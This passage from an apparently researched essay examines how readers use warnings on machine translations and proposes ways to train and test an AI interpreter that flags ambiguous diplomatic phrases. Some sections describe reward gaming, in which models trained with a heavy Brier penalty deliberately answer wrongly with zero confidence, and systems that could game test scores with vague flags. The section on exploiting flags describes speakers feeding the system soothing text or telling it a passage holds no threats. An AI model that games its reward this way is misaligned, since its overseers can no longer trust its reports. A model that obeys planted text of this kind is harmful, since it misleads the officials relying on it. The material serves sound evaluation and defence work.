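Other studies concern political analysis, where a model has more freedom than in translation. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) gave equivalent instructions in Russian and Ukrainian to analyse the same document from a Ukrainian civil society group, and the answers differed in ideology and conclusions. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) compared eleven models and found that prompt language explained about five times as much of the variation in what the models treated as politically neutral as the choice of model did.

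If translation behaves similarly, two delegations using the same model could get different slants because each gives it instructions in its own language. Checking with a second model would not help much, since Amayuelas and colleagues found that the models tended to shift in the same direction. An easy precaution would be to translate important phrases twice, once with instructions in each side's language, and compare the results.

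A proper test would need phrases for which both sides' preferred wording is known. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*, by Shabat, Guy and Radinsky, provides something similar for the war in Ukraine. It pairs neutral English statements about events with texts from Russian-oriented and Ukrainian-oriented news outlets and Telegram channels, so a tester can measure which side's account a model's wording resembles.

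## Experiments on how readers use warnings about a translation

Even a system that noticed every ambiguous phrase would help only if people used its warnings well. Over-reliance means accepting a machine translation that is wrong in a way that matters, as when a minister answers a threat as if it were a courtesy. Readers can also under-rely on a sound translation by rejecting it, or by holding up a reply for an hour while staff check a plain sentence.

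Researchers have tested warnings on doctors, professional translators and members of the public. Nearly all the experiments concern errors of content, such as a garbled medical instruction, so they are better evidence of how people treat warnings in general than of how they would treat a note about tone.

### Reading without a warning

*Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting* (Lopez Vera, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI interpreter translates a patient's idiom for tightness in the chest as "discomfort" instead of "pressure". The doctor may put off further tests because nothing in the fluent English suggests a problem. Lopez Vera calls this a "confidence illusion", since the machine's output sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong. An experiment in a Washington museum shows how real readers behave without a warning.

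In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 452 visitors short Spanish messages with English translations and asked which of two photographs matched each message. Two of the four translations contained errors. In one message, the speaker had stepped on a floor with letters and signs in many languages. The translation read "Write letters and signs of many languages", which pointed readers to a photograph of sticky notes on a wall.

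Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed the errors and chose the right photographs anyway. Those with little or no Spanish chose worse when the translation was misleading, and were no less confident. The 63 who knew no Spanish did not reliably notice even clumsy English such as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase", though with so few people the test could have missed some ability to notice errors. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these visitors relied on the translations because they had no way to check them, not because they thought them correct.

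Clumsy wording is a poor guide to whether a translation is accurate. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) points out that clumsy wording lowers readers' trust more than errors of meaning do, although errors of meaning can mislead them more. Current systems rarely write clumsily, so readers have even this clue less often.

### Quality scores and back-translations

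A warning can come from quality estimation, in which a program predicts how good a translation is without comparing it to a correct human translation. Developers train the program on original texts paired with translations that people have rated. It may score a whole sentence or mark the words that look wrong.

Users can do back-translation without a special program by having the machine translate its output back into the original language and comparing the result with the original text.

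Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*. Sixty-five physicians who knew no Chinese read 28 sentences from emergency department instructions, with Google's Chinese translations, and said whether they would give each translation to a patient. They first decided without help. Then 30 of them saw a label based on quality estimation, and 35 saw a back-translation.

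The labels ranged from "consistent with the source" to a warning that the translation missed significant parts. The underlying scores ran from −1 to 1, but the middle label covered only scores between 0.072 and 0.101, so a tiny difference in score could change the label.

Mehandru and colleagues weighted each decision by the physician's confidence, so that a confident mistake lowered the score more than a hesitant one. With labels, the average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 out of 100. With back-translations, it rose only from 7.9 to 8.6. But back-translations worked much better than labels on dangerous errors. When Google mistranslated "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee", 91% of the physicians with a back-translation correctly withheld the translation, compared with 37% of those with a label. The quality estimation program had labeled two of the nine riskiest translations as consistent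 with the source.

The two warnings therefore reduced different mistakes. Physicians with labels were better at accepting sound translations (less under-reliance), while those with back-translations were better at rejecting bad ones (less over-reliance). A hospital most concerned about rare but dangerous mistranslations might reasonably prefer back-translation, despite its unimpressive average.

Back-translation can also reassure people without good reason. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021), 52 English speakers wrote messages for web forms, such as a special request to a hotel, using a system that translated the messages into Czech or Estonian. Seeing a back-translation raised their confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale but did not significantly improve the quality of the translations.

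### How a back-translation hides a lost tone

Mehandru and colleagues name two weaknesses of back-translation. Translating the text back into the source language can introduce errors that make a good translation look bad, and it can also hide errors in the first translation by correcting them.

A change in tone is especially easy to miss when a speaker checks a translation by having it translated back. One example is the sarcastic German remark that Gemini 2.5 Flash turned into sincere English praise. If that praise were translated back, the German would probably be much like the original, because the sarcasm lay in how the speaker meant the words. The speaker would read it as sarcastic again and conclude that the English was fine.

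A back-translation can also hide a connotation that the translation has added. If a machine had translated Prueher's "very sorry for their loss" as *feichang baoqian*, the back-translation would probably have read "very sorry", and the ambassador would have had no sign that the Chinese implied some fault.

People may overlook or forgive lost content even when a translation visibly differs from the original. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) told participants that a system had translated English passages into Chinese and back, but the researchers had actually prepared the results. One version was an easy-to-read paraphrase by ChatGPT-4. In the other, a researcher had restored content that the paraphrase had dropped. The 306 participants saw one version or the other beside the original and rated its quality from 1 to 7.

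For simple stories, the fuller version scored 0.58 points higher. For two passages from the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, the difference was only 0.02, although the fuller version shared more of its vocabulary with the original (45%, against 14% for the paraphrase). Participants gave a single overall mark, so some may have noticed the missing content but preferred the easier reading anyway. Mao and colleagues also collected ratings for the two versions at different times. Still, the sentences from Aurelius averaged 72 words, and diplomatic notes can be just as dense. An official comparing two versions of such a sentence could easily miss that one omits "at present".

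A more basic problem for diplomacy is that back-translation helps the sender, who can read the original language and knows what the message was supposed to mean, rather than the recipient. Rubio would have learned nothing from seeing his English version translated back into Chinese.

### Four kinds of feedback

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tested a wider range of warnings on 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish. Each participant read 20 pieces of English guidance about COVID-19 with Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed checking by someone bilingual. Half of the translations needed checking. Participants made each decision twice, first on their own and then after seeing one of four kinds of feedback.

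Two kinds of warning included a judgement of the translation, either as highlighting on suspect Spanish words or as a short explanation written by a language model. Participants who saw a back-translation had to compare it with the English original themselves. Participants also had to make their own judgement when they saw a table of questions about the guidance, which gave one answer based on the English original and one based on the back-translation, with colours to show whether the two matched.

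| Feedback | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Written explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Table of questions | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Participants made significantly better decisions with every kind of warning except highlighting than they did unaided. The highlights probably failed because they marked words in a language the participants couldn't read.

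Ki and colleagues define over-reliance on the feedback as changing a correct decision to a wrong one, and under-reliance on it as failing to correct a wrong decision. Participants who saw written explanations were the most likely to change a correct decision to a wrong one. Those in the other three groups recognised good translations more often than bad ones, so most of their remaining mistakes came from trusting bad translations.

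Participants rated the explanations, the back-translations and the table equally helpful, at an average of 4.39 out of 5, although they made correct decisions more often with the table. The judges in the 2015 military trial likewise praised clarification questions that had not improved the conversations.

### When people act on every highlight

In a newer experiment, participants received the translation, as a minister would. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 45 people listen to French speech and read a machine's English translation. Participants decided which sentences, if any, to send to a professional for retranslation before a separate AI program answered a question using only the English text.

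One group had no help, one saw a transcript of the speech, and one saw highlights on suspect parts of the English translation. In 11 of the 16 passages, a translation error would make the program answer wrongly unless the participant caught it. A correct answer earned up to 12 points, with points deducted for each sentence sent, and a wrong answer lost 6 points.

| Help | Correct answers | Average final score |
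|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlights | 70.0% | 38.5 |

Highlights produced the most correct answers and the lowest score, because people often sent whatever was highlighted. They reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance.

Whether that is a bad result depends on how serious a mistake is. Going by these averages, people with highlights gave about 0.9 fewer wrong answers over the 16 questions and earned about 13.5 fewer points on the answers they got right. If the penalty for each wrong answer had been more than about 16 points instead of 6, and people had behaved the same way, those with highlights would have scored higher than those with no help. Mistakes are surely serious enough to justify the highlights in a message that might start a war, but they may not be in a routine note about visas.

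The highlights in this game were probably better than a live system's, because the program that produced them had a correct transcript. Each group also had only 15 people. As the game went on, participants with only basic French did not get better at spotting errors and tended to send more sentences, and a minister who knows no French would presumably do no better than they did.

Professional translators can check a highlight for themselves. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) recruited 42 of them, and 24 corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch in the main experiment. Some saw no highlights. Others saw highlights based on a quality estimation model, the translation model's own uncertainty, or earlier human translators' edits. The researchers had also planted 13 critical errors, such as a reversed negation or a wrong number.

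Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of the planted errors, but they were not consistently faster, and their texts were not clearly better on average. Translators into Italian changed more than twice as much text with highlights as without, while translators into Dutch changed about a third less. There were only three translators for each language and type of highlight, so individual habits may explain part of this difference between languages.

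Most of the translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors, and some called them a distraction. Even the highlights based on human corrections did not convince them that highlighting was useful. Ki and colleagues' participants had valued the explanations as much as a table that worked better, so users can overrate or underrate a warning.

### Tools that customers left alone

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, and the warnings appeared on the screen whether or not anyone had asked for them. Ordinary users can ignore a feature, as the makers of Logovista found. This English–Japanese translation program was sold in Japan from 1992 until at least the end of 2012, and linguists wrote its grammar rules and dictionary by hand. *The Logovista English–Japanese Machine Translation System* (Wright, 2026) reports that search spaces of around 10³⁵ possible analyses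 for a sentence were not unusual.

The developers worked hard on tools that let customers help with the choice. A user could mark which words in a sentence belonged together, or pick among alternative Japanese wordings for a word or phrase. The tools worked, but customers rarely used them. Wright says they "overwhelmingly preferred fully automatic translation", even when the output was imperfect.

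Wright, the main author of the translation engine, wrote this account partly from memory about 13 years after leaving the project, and it gives no usage figures. The customers were ordinary buyers of commercial software, who may have had little to lose from a clumsy sentence. A foreign ministry that has received an ultimatum has more reason to look at the alternatives.

Logovista's tools also required more effort from the user than a flag does. The user had to suspect a problem, open the right tool and understand the grammar of the English sentence, which the customer may have bought the program to avoid doing. The record is good evidence against relying on a menu of alternatives that the reader must look for, but much weaker evidence about a short note that appears automatically beside the few phrases that need it.

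Users are also unlikely to want a translation withheld until a human has checked it. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025) cites earlier research in which users disliked having doubtful translations hidden and preferred a warning. A system that refers a phrase to a human could therefore show its own translation in the meantime, clearly marked as unchecked.

### From volunteers to ministers and commanders

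None of these experiments tested ministers or commanders. *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, by Martindale and Carpuat, comes closest to government work. It studied a task from intelligence analysis in which readers scan machine translations to decide which documents are relevant. Showing readers additional machine translations of the same text made their decisions significantly more accurate. However, deciding whether a document concerns missiles is easier than deciding whether its author is making a threat.

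A minister who can't read the original is in much the same position as the museum visitors, except that she, unlike most of the volunteers, has advisers. An adviser who knows the language is more like Sarti and colleagues' translators, and can often settle a doubt in a minute by reading the surrounding text. A highlight alone may be enough for the adviser, who can work out the other reading, but the minister needs to be told what it is.

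Time pressure could weaken any of these warnings. The table of questions worked best when people could study it at leisure, and a commander with two minutes to answer a ship's radio call would not have time to read it. Han and colleagues deducted points for checking, but for the commander, checking would delay the reply, and the other ship might take the silence as an answer.

The experiments also contained far more errors than real traffic would. About half of the translations were faulty in the studies by Mehandru, Ki and Xiao and their colleagues, and more than two-thirds of the passages in Han and colleagues' game contained errors. If a system flags 80% of doubtful phrases and 10% of clear ones, about 89% of its flags are justified when half of all phrases are doubtful, but only 14% are when 2% are doubtful. Volunteers who learned to trust frequent, mostly correct warnings are therefore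 a poor guide to how an official would respond after dismissing a series of false ones.

Finally, each experiment measured people against a known answer, which Wang Yi's idiom does not have. For Rubio, over-reliance would have meant replying as if the printed wording were the only possible one, and under-reliance would have meant worrying at length about a phrase whose tone made no difference. To find out whether a flag prevents either mistake, researchers would have to compare the replies officials draft with and without it, and check whether those replies would still be suitable if the other reading were right.

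### What a flag could look like

Wang's idiom can illustrate four possible forms:

| Form | What the reader might see | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Score | "Estimated quality: 93 out of 100" | any sign that the tone is in doubt |
| Highlight | I hope you will **act accordingly** | the other reading |
| Two renderings | "act accordingly" or "conduct yourself well" | why the difference matters |
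| One sentence | "This may be advice or a reprimand, and thanking him would suit only advice." | a way to check the claim |

A quality score is the least suitable warning for this purpose. Quality estimation predicts whether a translation is good, and both English versions of the idiom could score well because both are defensible. The physicians' results suggest that a score can help people accept sound sentences, but a high score beside an ambiguous phrase would encourage readers to trust a translation they should question.

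A highlight shows readers where to look, but those who can't read the original can only ignore it or send the phrase to a linguist. Han and colleagues' participants often sent it. That is acceptable when a linguist is available and the message is important.

Two renderings give the reader something to compare. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* reports that some people already run a text through several translation tools for this reason, and Martindale and Carpuat's result supports the practice. But two tools may differ only in wording, or may both miss the same reading. When the system flags an ambiguity, it should therefore give two renderings, one for each reading that would call for a different response.

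A sentence about the consequences best addresses the complaint of the colonel in the *mokusatsu* essay, who did not want a list of dictionary meanings. It tells a busy reader whether the doubt affects the decision at hand. If the system cannot name anything that depends on which meaning is correct, that is a good reason not to raise the flag.

No published experiment seems to have tested such a sentence. The closest equivalents are Ki and colleagues' written explanations, which averaged 46 words and assessed the translation in general without saying what might follow from an error. They led readers to change more right decisions to wrong ones than any other feedback did. A fluent sentence about what Wang might have meant could be just as persuasive when wrong, and a minister would have no way to notice the mistake.

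Printing the two renderings above the sentence would reduce that risk, because the reader could judge whether they differ as described. An adviser who knows Chinese should also get the original characters. The note would still fit in three lines, and the adviser could correct it before the minister acts on it.

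## A way to train and test selective flagging

A three-line note helps a minister only if most sentences come without one. No published system decides which diplomatic phrases to flag, but researchers have built most of the necessary parts for other uses, such as helping shoppers and answering questions about financial tables. A developer could combine these parts into the design below. Nobody has tested the full design, and the values of *p*, *L*, *r* and *c* in the examples are invented.

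### When a flag is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the speaker meant the other reading, the one missing from the rendering. *L* is the loss if the recipient misses it, *r* the chance that a flag prevents that loss, and *c* the cost of the flag in time and attention. Without a flag, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, it is *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*), plus *c*. The flag is therefore worth raising when

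*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*

Suppose the penalty is 100 points for missing a threat and 5 points for each flag, and that a flag prevents the larger penalty half the time. The system should then flag any phrase for which *p* is above 5 ÷ (100 × 0.5), or 0.1.

For example, a system might translate "We will answer this attack" into a language with separate words for a verbal reply and for retaliation. It chooses the word for a verbal reply but assigns a probability of 0.3 to the speaker meaning retaliation. The product is 15, which is above 5, so the system flags the phrase. If the speaker adds that the ambassador will deliver the answer by letter on Monday, that probability might fall to 0.02. The product is then 1, and the system does not flag the phrase.

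Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a more general rule for AI agents that can ask questions. The agent estimates how much better it would do after hearing the answer than by acting now, and asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In tests that included medical diagnosis and online shopping, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative asked whenever confidence fell below a fixed level, which the researchers had to reset for each task. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also warns that a fixed threshold on probability alone may not be the best rule, because the benefit of stepping in depends on other things too. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people follow a similar rule, asking when acting on their best guess could turn out much worse than acting with the answer.

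The values of *r* and *c* have to come from experiments with readers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) provides rough figures. When researchers added expressions of doubt to exactly the turns where an AI partner was wrong, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. The warnings prevented about 42% of the mistaken acceptances, which suggests an *r* of roughly 0.4. When the system placed the warnings itself, acceptance of the wrong turns it caught fell only from 57% to 41%, for an *r* of about 0.28. Acceptance of correct turns it flagged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. The differences in this second setup were not statistically significant, so the figures are only a starting point.

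With an *r* of 0.28, the threshold in the example rises from 0.1 to about 0.18. The drop from 87% to 49% also suggests that a false alarm does more harm than taking up reading time, because the reader may reject a sound rendering. With *r* back at 0.5, a penalty of 10 points for each false alarm, on top of the usual 5, would raise the threshold to 0.25. The phrase at 0.3 would still narrowly qualify.

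Long notes should carry a larger penalty than short ones. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies no penalty to messages up to a word limit and then increases it steadily, and a developer could do the same for flags. A flag that both delegations can see should carry an additional penalty, because it may expose an ambiguity the speaker intended. In that case the speaker may not have meant one reading rather than the other, so *p* has to stand for the share of competent listeners who would take the other reading.

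### Who sets the loss

*L* depends on politics as much as language, so the software's developer is poorly suited to choose it. Dong and colleagues set the stakes in their guessing games themselves, awarding 1 point for naming the right animal and 10 for the right diagnosis. A delegation could set its own value of *L* for each topic before a meeting.

Only the ratio of *L* to *c* matters, so nobody would need to put a price on a war. Staff could ask the minister how many useless notes she would read to avoid missing one threat. If she says twenty, *L* is 100 when *c* is 5. If she would read only two to avoid a misunderstanding about visas, *L* is 10 and the threshold rises to 1, so the system would never flag a phrase about visas.

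Letting the model choose *L* would be risky. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found country-specific biases in the actions that language models recommend, particularly where military escalation was possible. A model with such a bias might rate one country's threats as graver than another's and flag them more often. But a table fixed by topic would miss a threat made during fisheries talks. A reasonable compromise is for the model to sort each sentence into categories such as "threat", "commitment" and "courtesy", while the delegation sets *L* for each category. The model could still sort unfairly, but staff can check its categories more easily than a value of *L* it chose itself.

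The minister may not be the best person to set the values alone, because a low *L* means fewer awkward notes and fewer recorded warnings that she ignored. Her ministry could set them and log any changes. The table is sensitive because it shows what the delegation fears most. Two delegations that share a system would need to agree on one table for the flags that both can see.

### Labels from several linguists

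To learn *p*, a model needs phrases already labeled with an estimate of it. A developer could have ten linguists read each phrase twice, first by itself and then with the surrounding conversation, and record how they interpret it each time. If seven interpret it as advice and three as a reprimand, the training data should keep the 70/30 split instead of storing "advice" as the right answer.

One linguist's opinion is not enough to establish what is ambiguous. For *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025), two annotators labelled the same set of translated language puzzles, either choosing an answer or marking the item undecidable. They agreed closely overall, but one marked 22 items undecidable and the other marked 106, with only eight in common.

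*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition for systems that learn from such disagreement. Systems had to predict how labels were distributed across annotators in one task, and which label each annotator would choose in another. Predicting individual choices could be useful in diplomacy, because linguists from Beijing and Taipei may hear the same idiom differently, and a delegation wants to know how it sounds to people like the speaker.

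Ten linguists are still too few to settle a single phrase. If a tenth of all linguists would choose the second reading, a panel of ten would miss it about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), so a unanimous panel doesn't prove that *p* is below the threshold of 0.1. The model has to learn from patterns across thousands of phrases, and the developer should use larger panels for the kinds of phrase where mistakes would be most serious.

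The linguists also need a common way to record how much the context mattered. *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) uses scales from 0 to 3, where 0 means the sentence is clear alone and 3 means a translator without the context would probably get it wrong. It has separate scales for pronouns, word meanings and logical relations, and includes tone under logical relations. Tone should have its own scale when linguists rate diplomatic phrases.

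### How raters can train flags away

Developers usually finish training an AI assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer a clean translation to the same translation with a note beneath it, this process will teach the assistant to leave out the note.

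Raters seem to dislike doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that they marked down hedged wording but did not favour emphatic confidence over plain statements. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached random confidence scores to responses and found that reward models gave higher rewards to those with high scores, even when the responses were bad.

Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with the hedge. When the hedge came before the right answer, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

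Fein and colleagues also offer a partial fix. They compared a reward model's internal activity on hedged and direct answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed that component before the model scored the answers. This reduced the bias in all five models. The same bias probably affects flags, because they use words like "may" and "could also" even when the system is certain that a phrase has two readings.

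One problem is that raters judge too early. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) argue that raters who see only the next response will prefer a complete answer based on a guess to a question that leaves the job unfinished. In their method, the rater answers the question and sees the assistant's response before choosing between asking and answering directly. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions. Training on such judgements, which the researchers simulated from existing data, improved answers by 4–5% over the usual method.

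For flags, a rater could read a translation with or without the note, draft a reply, and then learn what the speaker meant. But the rater would then be judging the flag in hindsight. Flags raised at a *p* of 0.3 will turn out to be unnecessary seven times in ten, and if raters treat each of those as a mistake, the model will still learn not to raise them. The developer can avoid this by computing the reward from the delegation's numbers. In the running example, a necessary flag earns 45 points (100 × 0.5, minus 5) and an unnecessary one loses 5. At a *p* of 0.3 the average is +10, so the model still learns to raise the flag.

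### Paying a model for honest probabilities

The rule also needs a model that reports *p* honestly. A developer can encourage this with the Brier loss, the squared difference between the probability *q* that the model gives to a reading and the outcome, which is 1 if the speaker meant that reading and 0 if not.

Suppose that the true odds are 70/30. A model that reports 70% loses 0.3² when the likelier reading proves right and 0.7² when it proves wrong, so its average loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A model that reports certainty loses nothing 70% of the time and a full point otherwise, for an average of 0.30. More generally, if the true probability is *t*, the expected loss is

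*t*(1 − *t*) + (*q* − *t*)²

The first term comes from the ambiguity itself, so no probability the model outputs can reduce it. The second term is zero only when the model outputs the true probability. This makes the scoring rule proper, meaning that the true probability gets the best expected score. The arithmetic is the same if a developer scores the model against ten linguists' labels, seven for one reading and three for the other.

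Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this loss in *Beyond Binary Rewards* to train a 7-billion-parameter model. Its reward was one point for a right answer, minus the Brier loss on its stated confidence. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, against 0.37 for a model rewarded only for right answers. Accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On other kinds of question, the gap was 0.21, against 0.46. That is a large improvement, but 0.21 is still twice the threshold in the running example. A system trained on trade talks would need new tests before anyone relied on its probabilities for military threats.

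The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained small models with the Brier loss alone, and accuracy fell almost to zero. By the end, a model might answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which was perfectly calibrated because the answer was certain to be wrong.

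They also tried doubling the Brier loss while still giving one point for a right answer. Accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on the hardest questions in one set and from 63% to 53% on the easiest. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If it tries its best and reports 30% confidence, its expected score is 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0% confidence, it scores 0. With the ordinary Brier loss, an honest attempt has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09, so trying is better. A translation model trained with too heavy a Brier loss could likewise produce a rendering that no listener would accept and truthfully report that it was wrong.

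These experiments used questions with one known answer, but a system that flags ambiguity has to assign probabilities to several readings, each with its own rendering. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on Damani and colleagues' reward to train models to reason about a distribution of answers, which is closer to what a delegation needs.

### Learning when to speak up

Clarifying questions and flags both interrupt someone because a phrase is unclear, so experiments on questions are the best available guide to training flags. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, gave a model a reward of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and a penalty of 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous query or asking about a clear one. A second reward measured how much the user's reply raised the probability that a separate, fixed model gave to the correct answer, so vague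 questions earned little.

On questions about financial tables, the trained model asked about 87.3% of the ambiguous queries and 26.0% of the clear ones. A model told to decide for itself when to ask did much worse, asking about 32.9% of the ambiguous queries and 41.0% of the clear ones. But even the trained model would interrupt too often for diplomacy. About 16% of the queries in that dataset were ambiguous, so roughly 39% of its questions would have been about ambiguous queries. If only 2% of phrases were ambiguous, about 6% of its questions would be about ambiguous phrases.

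Zhao, Fang and Cheng (*When and What to Ask*, 2026) used a harsher scheme, deducting 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for asking a question that missed the point. They made their training queries by removing information from ordinary questions or adding false claims, so every query was flawed. A developer who built training data for flagging this way, without adding plenty of clear phrases, would train a system to flag everything.

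Training the decision to flag separately from the translation may be safest. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, tested this in a shopping game where an assistant had to identify the item a customer meant and lost 0.1 points for each question it asked. An ordinary model asked in 51.9% of the cases that needed no question and failed to ask in 73.9% of those that did. Most of its questions weren't about which item the customer meant. The researchers then trained a model to imitate ideal play, froze it, and trained only a small add-on that chose between the question and the answer the model had drafted. The add-on scored 0.940, about the same as imitation alone (0.938), while two standard methods that continued training the whole model scored lower than imitation.

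Deciding whether to ask was unusually easy in the game, because the assistant received a list of the items the customer could mean and didn't need to ask when the list had only one. An AI interpreter has to come up with the possible readings itself. Still, the division of labour suits an interpreter, because a developer could adjust how often it flags ambiguity without changing how well it translates.

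Imitation doesn't always work so well. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), a model trained on example conversations scored 0.46 on a writing task that required asking the user for details, lower than the untrained model's 0.50. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 0.65. Writing tasks have no short list of possible questions to copy, and diplomatic conversations are probably more like writing tasks than like the shopping game.

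### A score that counts useless flags

Recall is the share of phrases needing a flag that the system flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are needed. Both should take account of the stakes. Suppose a test contains five phrases that need a flag, four on minor points with an *L* of 25 each and one threat with an *L* of 100. A system that flags the four minor phrases and misses the threat has a recall of 80%, but its recall weighted by *L* is 50%.

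A system can easily get perfect recall by flagging everything, or perfect precision by flagging only the most obvious phrase. Net benefit is harder to game. It is the losses that all flags prevent minus the losses they cause. The table assumes 1,000 phrases, of which 20 need a flag, with *L* at 100, *r* at 0.5 and *c* at 5.

| Strategy | Flags | Recall | Precision | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
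| Flag everything | 1,000 | 100% | 2% | −4,000 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0% | none to count | 0 |
| Flag one obvious phrase | 1 | 5% | 100% | 45 |
| Flag 80% of doubtful phrases and 10% of clear ones | 114 | 80% | 14% | 230 |

The last system has poor precision but does the most good, because missing a threat does so much harm in this example. If *L* were 50, its net benefit would be −170, and the delegation would do better without it.

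Scores that count only correct answers encourage the opposite fault, guessing, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Their paper proposes an alternative, which Tan and colleagues describe as a quiz with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and a penalty for a wrong one. If the penalty is 3 points, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%. A test of flags could likewise give the system the values of *L* and *c* and then change them. At a *p* of 0.3, the system should flag a phrase when *L* is 100 but not when *L* is 20. A system that had only memorised a list of famous ambiguous phrases would flag them in both cases.

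A system could also avoid being wrong by keeping its flags vague. "This phrase may carry other connotations" is true of almost anything. The test should give credit only when the flag names the other reading and linguists agree that the reading is real. Testers should also count as flags any doubts slipped into the translation itself, such as "act accordingly (or else)". Otherwise a system could warn the reader constantly without penalty.

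### The same phrase in different settings

To check that a system uses context, a tester can place one phrase in several conversations. The system should flag "We will answer this attack" when it stands alone, but not when the next sentence mentions a letter. *Vision-Grounded Machine Interpreting* (2025) used a similar design, testing ambiguous sentences such as "The doctor gave him a plaster" with no context, with a matching picture or description, and with a description of an unrelated scene.

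The unrelated context is needed because without it a system could learn that long passages rarely require a flag, and score well without understanding them. To make sure the invented passages have no giveaway wording, testers should also check that a simple program that looks only at short runs of words can't guess which passages settle the meaning. Khebour and Krishnaswamy used such a program to check their artificial training examples, and it could tell them from real ones only slightly better than chance.

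A separate test is needed to check whether the system treats governments equally. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave language models legally equivalent scenarios about international conflicts and swapped the countries. As a control, it reworded the opening sentence and kept the countries the same, to measure how much the answers varied when only the wording changed. Two of the models rejected a scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, while the other models did so in at most 2.8%. A tester could attribute the same ambiguous warning to different governments and compare how often the system flags it, which reading it prints first and how severe it makes the warning sound.

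A fair test compares how often the system flags each government's phrases when the linguists were similarly divided on them. Equal numbers of flags are the wrong target because one government may use more idioms than another, or have a record that makes the harsher reading more likely. A system that flags nothing would also pass this test, so testers should report the result together with net benefit.

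They should also check their own translations. For the experiment in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), a model translated 12 descriptions of items for sale from English into Korean. In four of them it added a friendly closing line, such as an invitation to message the seller. A Korean speaker on the team noticed and removed the lines. Otherwise, the researchers could have mistaken the effect of the added lines for an effect of language on bargaining.

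### Speakers who exploit flags

Once negotiators know that the other side's system flags ambiguous phrases, some will try to exploit it. A speaker could fill a statement with harmless double meanings until the reader stops looking at the notes, then make a real threat. Limiting the number of flags would make this easier, because the harmless phrases could use them all up. It would be safer to show the flags in order of *p* × *L* × *r*, so that the threat comes first however many harmless phrases surround it.

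A speaker could also use the flag to deliver a threat. A minister could say something polite with a faint second meaning, count on the system to spell out the threat, and deny it afterwards. The note should therefore say how likely the harsh reading is. The panel's split is useful here, because a speaker can easily invoke a reading that one linguist in ten hears, and it is hard to prove that the speaker meant it. Conversely, a speaker could try to avoid a flag by adding a soothing sentence that lowers the system's estimate without committing the speaker to anything, or even by telling the system directly that the passage contains no threats.

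Testers can pay a team that knows how the system works to try to get a threat past it, or to make it produce as many useless flags per page as possible. They should use these attempts in later training but recruit new attackers for the final test, because the system may learn to recognise only the old tricks.

### A negotiation with flags on and off

A developer could start with AI players, which are cheap to run. Mohammed and colleagues' Diplomacy experiments included games in a single language, games without messages and games with random messages. These controls helped separate the effect of translation from the effect of talking at all. But the same three powers spoke the foreign language in every mixed-language game, so the results may partly reflect those powers' positions on the board. A trial of flags should rotate the languages among the powers.

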